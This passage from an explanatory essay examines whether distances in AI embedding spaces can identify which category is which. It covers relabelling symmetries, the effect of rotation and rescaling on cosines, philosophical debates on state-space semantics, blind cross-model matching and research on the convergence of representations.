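To test whether the models used this structure, David and Fomin asked which day follows another and replaced the model's internal vector for the named day with its vector for a different day. In the large Gemma model, the answer always changed to the day after the substitute, in the scrambled order under one prompt and the ordinary order under the other. This shows that the model takes the day's identity from that vector and applies the order in the prompt. But the researchers acknowledge that the model may not use the ring, since it would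 give the same answers if it found the substitute's name in the list and read off the next item. Its accuracy on questions of one to six steps in the new order fits that possibility. It was right 57% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 100% of the time when it worked through the list one day at a time.

At the position of the day's name, the vectors still followed the ordinary order of the week, and the scrambled order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. In a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, the ordinary order remained stronger even there, with a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for the scrambled order.

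Weekdays have a strong order to override, so the researchers also tested common nouns such as "apple", "river" and "chair". They call these tokens arbitrary and "meaning-free", although the nouns have meanings and lack only a standard order. When the prompt arranged the nouns in a family tree, their vectors separated by generation. The model had no existing family tree of these nouns to retrieve, so the structure must have come from the prompt. For the weekdays, David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds a new geometry or rearranges the old one.

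### What a name has to do

The essential function of a name in training is to show which occurrences are of the same word. Parra's renaming preserved this because it always gave each word the same replacement. If it had instead given "raven" a new name at every occurrence, the word's column in the table above would have split into three, each with a single 1. A model that treated names as unrelated symbols could then not have learned that the thing in Poe's poem also has a nest.

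Spelling can add information, because language models often split words into pieces. "Blackbird" and "bluebird" may share a piece, which can lead the model to relate them before it has seen either word used much. David and Fomin chose nouns without shared pieces to rule this out. Giving each word an arbitrary replacement removes such clues, so a model is exactly invariant to renaming only if it treats every word as one indivisible symbol.

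A familiar name has more effect in a trained model because it brings back relations the model learned from earlier use. This is why "Monday" starts out next to "Tuesday" and smaller models have difficulty adopting the new calendar. Such relations come from shared inputs, shared contexts or explicit statements in a prompt. In the artificial languages and the small table, those sources make some items more alike than others, which produces groups such as red things or birds without any label for the group. The experiments therefore show how category structure can arise from use, but they don't separate category membership from similarity.

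## Whether distances alone can fix which category is which

The renaming experiments examine the pattern of distances that training produces. The reverse problem is to recover the category names from that pattern. Suppose someone has the complete table of distances among a model's categories, without the row labels, and a separate list of the category names. They must then match each name to its row.

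### Counting the relabellings

Rotating a space changes the coordinates but no distance. If Q is a rotation matrix, then QᵀQ is the identity, so

‖Qu − Qv‖² = (u − v)ᵀ QᵀQ (u − v) = ‖u − v‖².

Training the same model twice has a similar effect, as Ramidi and Scharp (2026) explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. Each run starts from random values, so the vector for "cat" points in a different direction each time, while its relations to the other vectors stay much the same. Ramidi and Scharp infer that a vector carries semantic information only through those relations, but a table of relations contains no names for the items it relates.

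Four names can be assigned to four rows in 4! = 24 ways. Some of these relabellings leave every entry of the table unchanged, and the number depends on the arrangement. The counts below include the relabelling that keeps every name in place. The last column gives the number of anchors (rows whose names are already known) needed to determine the remaining names, assuming a second copy of the table with the names attached.

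| Arrangement of four categories | Relabellings that preserve all distances | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|
| All six distances equal | 24 | 3 |
| Square | 8 | 2, at neighbouring corners |
| Rectangle with unequal sides | 4 | 1 |
| All six distances different | 1 | 0 |

If four categories sit at the corners of a square, the square's four rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and four reflections give eight ways to label them that produce the same table of distances, so the table can't fix which category is which. If all six distances differ, a relabelling that preserves the table has to map every pair of categories to itself. Each category is the only one common to its three pairs, so it has to keep its label.

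Irregular structure can therefore give every category a distinct position, whereas regular structure lets several labellings fit equally well. Examples of regular structure are the equal distances of neural collapse and the ring of weekdays, which fits 14 orders. In the five-word example, where the bat breaks the symmetry between birds and tools, only one assignment of words to points preserves the distances, even though three of the ten distances equal 1. The distances raven–hammer (5.66), raven–bat (1.41) and bat–saw (3.61) each occur once, so they fix the positions of those four words and leave one point for robin.

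Irregularity in the distances does not help, however, without the second, labelled table. Five names can be assigned to five unlabelled rows in 120 ways, and the distances give no reason to prefer any of them. Identifying the right assignment requires either anchors or another space in which the names are known.

Two real spaces never match exactly, so researchers look for the best match. If D and E are the two distance tables, they seek the permutation π that minimises

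Σ (D(i, j) − E(π(i), π(j)))²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. This is a form of the quadratic assignment problem, which is hard to solve for long lists. Ten items allow 3.6 million permutations, few enough to try them all, but 20 allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The irregularities also have to be larger than the disagreement between the tables. If the sides of a near-square differ by 1% and the two models disagree about each distance by 10%, all eight relabellings of the square will fit about equally well.

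### Layers of geometry

The calculation above used straight-line distances, but researchers could have used cosines or lists of neighbours. A change to the space can alter one of these while preserving another.

| Change to the space | Cosines | Distances | Order of neighbours by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the origin | Same | Same | Same |
| Adding one fixed vector to every item | Change | Same | Same |
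| Multiplying all coordinates by one factor | Same | All change by that factor | Same |
| Multiplying each coordinate by its own factor | Change | Change | Can change |

Subtracting 3 from both coordinates of the five words shows the effect in the second row. The raven moves to (2, −2), the robin to (2, −1) and the bat to (1, −1). The distances between the words don't change, but the cosine between raven and bat rises from 0.965 to 1 and the cosine between raven and robin falls from 0.983 to 0.949, so the raven's nearest neighbour by cosine is now the bat.

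Whitaker, Newman-Griffis and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of geometric properties of word embeddings on task performance*, removed geometric properties one by one from word2vec, GloVe and FastText embeddings. In the first version, they rotated, reflected, shifted or rescaled the whole space. In the second, they replaced each vector with its cosine distances to the 10,000 most frequent words, then used a small neural network to compress the result to the original number of dimensions. In the third, they kept only each word's five nearest neighbours and used the node2vec algorithm to build new vectors from them. In the last, they replaced every vector with random numbers.

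They tested the results in two ways. Intrinsic tests, such as rating the similarity of two words or sorting words into categories, use the vectors directly. Extrinsic tests use them as input to a model trained for another task, such as classifying film reviews. Rotation and reflection did not lower performance on either kind of test. Shifting the origin lowered performance on the intrinsic tests, which rely on cosines, but made little difference to the trained models. When only information about nearest neighbours was kept, performance on the extrinsic tests stayed close to its original level, while performance on the intrinsic tests remained far below its original level.

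In one variant of the neighbour version, Whitaker and colleagues also kept the cosine between each word and each of its five neighbours. These are the average scores with and without those cosines.

| Tests and information kept | FastText | word2vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic, neighbours and cosines | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.738 |
| Extrinsic, neighbours only | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.732 |
| Intrinsic, neighbours and cosines | 0.320 | 0.419 | 0.426 |
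| Intrinsic, neighbours only | 0.330 | 0.428 | 0.435 |

The distances to the neighbours added almost nothing beyond the neighbours' identities. The comparison between layers is less certain. The version that used distances to 10,000 words did worse on the extrinsic tests than the version that used five neighbours, even though those distances contain far more information. Whitaker and colleagues suggest that distant words add noise, but they acknowledge that compression may also have lost information, and the two versions used different compression methods.

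*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 embedding models on paired texts, such as questions and their answers, and measured how many nearest neighbours the two texts in each pair shared. Models with more overlap usually scored higher on the corresponding task, with rank correlations of up to 0.97 for translated sentences. On a set of statements paired with contradictions, the correlation was weak or absent.

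Cosines have a further weakness when training leaves the scale of each coordinate open. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple recommender systems, which predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors. Doubling the first coordinate of every user and halving that of every item changes no prediction. One common training objective penalises large values only in the product of the two sets of vectors, so it gives no reason to prefer any of these versions, although their cosines differ. In an extreme case, one permitted scaling makes every item's cosine with every other item zero. (The same kind of freedom led Park and colleagues to whiten their vectors.)

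If we divide each of the five words' first coordinates by 5, the bat is closer by cosine to the saw (0.955) and the hammer (0.943) than to the raven (0.919). Multiplying each user's first coordinate by 5 would keep the system's predictions the same.

The problem depends on the training objective. Steck and colleagues show that a second common objective, which penalises the user and item vectors separately, gives unique cosines, but they leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of meaning. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that their warning goes too far, because constraining all vectors to length 1 during training removes the ambiguity. Steck and colleagues had themselves suggested training on cosines directly, so the two papers disagree mainly about how general the problem is. A researcher who wants to match categories by cosine needs to know that training determined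 the cosines uniquely.

### Position as meaning

Philosophers argued about a similar problem before large embeddings existed. In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Paul Churchland defended a view that became known as state-space semantics. It has three premises:

1. A brain or network represents something by a pattern of activity, which is a point in a space with one axis for each neuron or unit.
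2. The content of the representation depends on where the point lies in relation to other points.
3. Two individuals have similar concepts to the extent that the corresponding points have similar positions.

On this view, sharing a concept is a matter of degree. Two people can share the concept of a bird without agreeing about everything birds do, provided their points for "bird" lie in similar places relative to their points for "fish", "bat" and other concepts.

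Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that one can't compare positions in two spaces without first deciding which axes correspond. A point at (5, 1) in one head and a point at (5, 1) in another have similar positions only if the first axis stands for the same thing in both, such as size. But whether two axes stand for the same thing is a question about content, so Churchland's theory presupposes what it was meant to explain. He could identify an axis by what makes the corresponding unit respond, but then a causal connection with the world would fix the axis's content, and position alone would not be enough.

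In *Content and cluster analysis* (2000), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained networks to classify colours, giving them differently encoded inputs and different numbers of hidden units. They then measured the distances among each network's internal vectors for the same colour samples and compared the resulting tables, much as representational similarity analysis does. Networks with different codes and numbers of units had similar tables. The comparison answers the objection as Fodor and Lepore first stated it, because no axis in one network has to correspond to an axis in another. Churchland used this work in his own reply to them.

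The comparison still depends on identified points. Laakso and Cottrell knew which row of each table belonged to which colour sample because they had shown all the networks the same samples. Without that record, they would have faced the relabelling problem again, and if the colours had been evenly spaced around a circle, many matchings would have fit the distances equally well. Without identified points, the defence of Churchland works only if the spaces are irregular enough and alike enough for the distances to identify the points.

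### Newman's objection

Max Newman raised a more basic difficulty in 1928, in an objection to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that, apart from our own perceptions, we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it, because any collection with enough members can have any given structure.

Suppose we pair a pen, a cup, a key, a coin and a lamp with the five words in any way, and define the "separation" between two objects as the distance between their words. The objects then have the same structure as the embeddings. This works for all 120 pairings and for any other five objects, so to claim that some relation among these objects has this structure is to claim only that there are five of them.

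The objection is a serious problem for anyone who holds that an embedding is about birds and tools just because it has the right structure, since in that sense it also has the structure of the objects on the desk. The objection no longer applies once we specify in advance which relation the embedding's distances should match. If "separation" means centimetres on the desk, the five objects will almost certainly not match the distances in the table. A comparison with people's similarity judgments, or with another model's measured distances, can fail in the same way, so a match is informative.

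### Matching without paired examples

Brett Roads and Bradley Love tested whether similarities alone can show which concepts match in *Learning as the unsupervised alignment of conceptual systems* (2020). They took embeddings of the same concepts from different sources, such as text and images, and paired the concepts across sources in different ways. For each pairing, they correlated the similarities among concepts in one source with the similarities among their counterparts in the other. More accurate pairings tended to have higher correlations, and adding concepts or sources made the correct pairing easier to distinguish.

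We can estimate how much extra concepts help by counting. Choosing one of the 10! pairings of ten concepts takes about 22 bits of information, which must come from 45 distances. For 100 concepts, the choice takes about 525 bits, but there are 4,950 distances, so each needs to supply less than a quarter as much. (This estimate is not from Roads and Love, and it treats the distances as if they were independent.) But finding the best pairing by computer becomes much harder with more concepts, because the number of possible pairings grows so quickly.

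Later work used a few known pairs as anchors, so the matching was not fully blind. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Aho and colleagues in which a simulated learner saw two new words and two new images and chose between the two ways of pairing them. The learner compared their similarities with those of concepts it already knew. Accuracy was about 80% with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Learning concepts in the order children acquire them worked better than learning them in random orders.

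According to Ramidi and Scharp, Schnaus and colleagues matched vision and language models without anchors by formulating the task as a quadratic assignment problem. With ten classes they could check every permutation, and the best one put up to 100% of the names on the right classes. A random permutation gets one name in ten right on average. They also built an image classifier without using paired images and texts, and it labelled 51.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

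Matching ten classes that include aeroplanes and frogs requires only broad agreement about which classes are similar. The researchers also knew that the ten names and the ten classes corresponded one to one. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the blind-matching experiments used restricted datasets, such as CIFAR-100 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, and argues that such results do not extend to large collections of real images and texts.

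In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues matched whole spaces of text embeddings using vec2vec, a method that trains translators between two models' spaces without using the same text embedded by both. Training requires that translated vectors resemble the target model's own vectors, and that a vector translated there and back returns to its starting point. The second requirement, called cycle consistency, isn't enough to identify the right translation, because a translator that swapped birds and tools in both directions would also satisfy it. The shape of the target space has to rule out such swaps. Jha and colleagues reported cosine similarities of up to 0.92 between translated vectors and the target model's own vectors for the same texts. Both models had learned from text, which makes the task easier than matching text with images.

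### A rotation that failed

If two models arranged their items in the same way, a rotation would be enough to map one space onto the other. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, tested this on 20 pairs of language models, each with a "teacher" and a "student". They gave both models the same questions, from the TruthfulQA set of factual questions or the GSM8K set of arithmetic problems, and recorded their internal vectors. Then they fitted maps from the teacher's vectors to the student's and tested them on other questions. The score was

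R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²,

where y is the student's vector, ŷ the predicted one and ȳ the average. Perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0.

| Map from teacher to student | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map fitted by ridge regression | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| The same, fitted to shuffled pairs | −0.274 | −0.218 |
| Rotation only | −0.557 | −1.290 |

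Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the models' spaces are compatible under general linear maps but not under rotation. The positive scores for ridge regression show that the spaces share information. But the negative scores for rotation are weaker evidence than they look, because the rotation could not shift or rescale its predictions, while R² compares them with a baseline that always predicts the student's average.

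A simple case shows how severe that handicap is. Suppose the rotated teacher vectors and the student's vectors have the same average and the same spread, and their coordinates correlate at r. Then R² equals 2r − 1 (a calculation not in the paper). The score is negative whenever r is below 0.5, and unrelated vectors score −1. In this case, −0.557 would correspond to a weak but nonzero correlation of about 0.22. A score of −1.290 would require a negative correlation, so a difference in average or spread probably contributed.

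For the same reason, the table doesn't show that rotation did worse than chance. The shuffled control used ridge regression, which can shrink its predictions towards the average when it finds no relationship. A fair control would have fitted a rotation to shuffled pairs. The test itself would have been fairer if it had centred both spaces and allowed one overall change of scale, neither of which affects relative distances.

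Still, the gap between the maps suggests that the models differ by more than a rotation. A general linear map can stretch some directions more than others, and stretching one coordinate was enough to move the bat closer to the saw than to the raven. Two spaces related by such a stretch share information but have different distances between items, so matching by distance may fail even though a map fitted to paired examples works. Other models may differ by something closer to a pure rotation. Koepke and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which a map restricted to rotations and reflections connected independently trained image-and-text models. In *SEMASIA*, a collection of vectors from about 1,700 vision models, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) say that models normally represent similar content in incompatible geometries, and they use paired items to align the models.

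### The convergence hypothesis

Blind matching would work more widely if all capable models were approaching the same arrangement. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images paired with captions. They found the ten nearest neighbours of each image in a vision model and of its caption in a language model, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

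Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size alone can raise some similarity scores. Measures that compare whole spaces find more chance similarity when the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of items. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers, and studies usually report the best-matching pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and repeated the entire analysis, including the choice of layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

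max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ)).

The correction reduced the correlation between language-model capability and linear centred kernel alignment, a measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A more local version of the alignment measure, which is sensitive to the distances between nearby items, showed no agreement after correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Their phrase for the global measures, "largely disappears", is a little strong, because a correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence of a trend in overall similarity.

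Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree only coarsely about which items are neighbours. With only 1,024 items, an image of a car may have another car as its neighbour because there are no closer alternatives. With millions, the nearest image in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption in the language model is about the same make. The overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still thousands of times higher than chance, but pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. When the comparison used the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between images and text held steady as the collection grew.

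Coarse agreement between models may be enough to match categories. Koepke and colleagues averaged the vectors in each ImageNet class and correlated the distances among these averages in vision and language models. The correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Over individual images, the agreement between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between vision models. These figures help explain how blind matching can succeed on ten broad classes even though the models differ in detail. They also suggest that blind matching will be harder for long lists of closely related categories, such as dog breeds, where the correct match depends on small differences in distance.

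*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons mixed up two distinctions, one between local and global structure and the other between which items are related and how far apart they are. To compare global structure without distances, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. Two models agree to the extent that their trees contain the same links. This agreement generally rose with model capability, as did agreement on nearest neighbours. Agreement weakened at both the local and global scales when the distances also had to match.

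How much it weakens depends on the strictness of the requirement. You and colleagues multiply each shared link by

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are its lengths in the two models, adjusted for overall scale, and τ sets the tolerance. At τ = 1, a link that is twice as long in one model counts for half. At τ = 0.0001, the strictest setting, even a 1% difference reduces its weight practically to zero. No two independently trained models are likely to pass that test, so the moderate settings say more about convergence.

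Agreement on links without lengths leaves more relabellings open. The spanning tree of the five words is a chain:

raven – robin – bat – saw – hammer.

The tree has the same shape when read backwards, with the raven swapped for the hammer and the robin for the saw. The distances rule out that swap because the bat is 1 unit from the robin and 3.61 from the saw, but agreement between two models on the tree alone would not rule it out. The order of the distances would be enough here, without their exact values. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that two learners with different training objectives can agree on that order while differing in their geometry.

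Researchers disagree about whether convergence is continuing. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. It also finds that separately trained vision and language models can agree more closely than models trained to align images with text, but they agree much less than two models trained on the same kind of data.

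### What a successful match assumes

If matching categories between two spaces using only distances beats chance by a wide margin, the distances carry information about which category in one space corresponds to which in the other. If every assignment fit the distances equally well, matching would do no better than chance. A successful match does not show that either space encodes category membership separately from similarity, because the method uses only similarities.

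The method also assumes that both lists contain the same categories. If "heron" replaced "hammer" in the list of words, the best permutation would still assign it to one of the five groups of images, perhaps the hammers. Real data often lack a one-to-one correspondence, since a picture can have many captions and a caption can suit many pictures. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions per image or more images per caption, the standard measures of neighbour overlap fell.

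The names come from the second space. Schnaus and colleagues could label groups of photographs because they knew which text vector belonged to which word. The word "robin" refers to robins because of how people use it, and comparing the two tables cannot establish that. A supporter of Churchland might answer that matching enough spaces, including some derived from perception, leaves nothing more to explain about reference. Fodor and Lepore could reply that a space derived from perception is connected to the world through the senses, so the explanation again depends on causes.

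Agreement between spaces also does not show that they have captured the structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp accept that independently trained embeddings share a structure but reject the Platonic explanation. The shared structure could come from the embedding algorithms, from how human brains process information, or from the data, which all come from human life on Earth.

The best match can also be ambiguous even when its score is high. Without the bat, for example, the other four words match a labelled copy of themselves perfectly in two ways. Researchers who report a blind match should therefore also report how well the next-best assignments fit and which names they swap.
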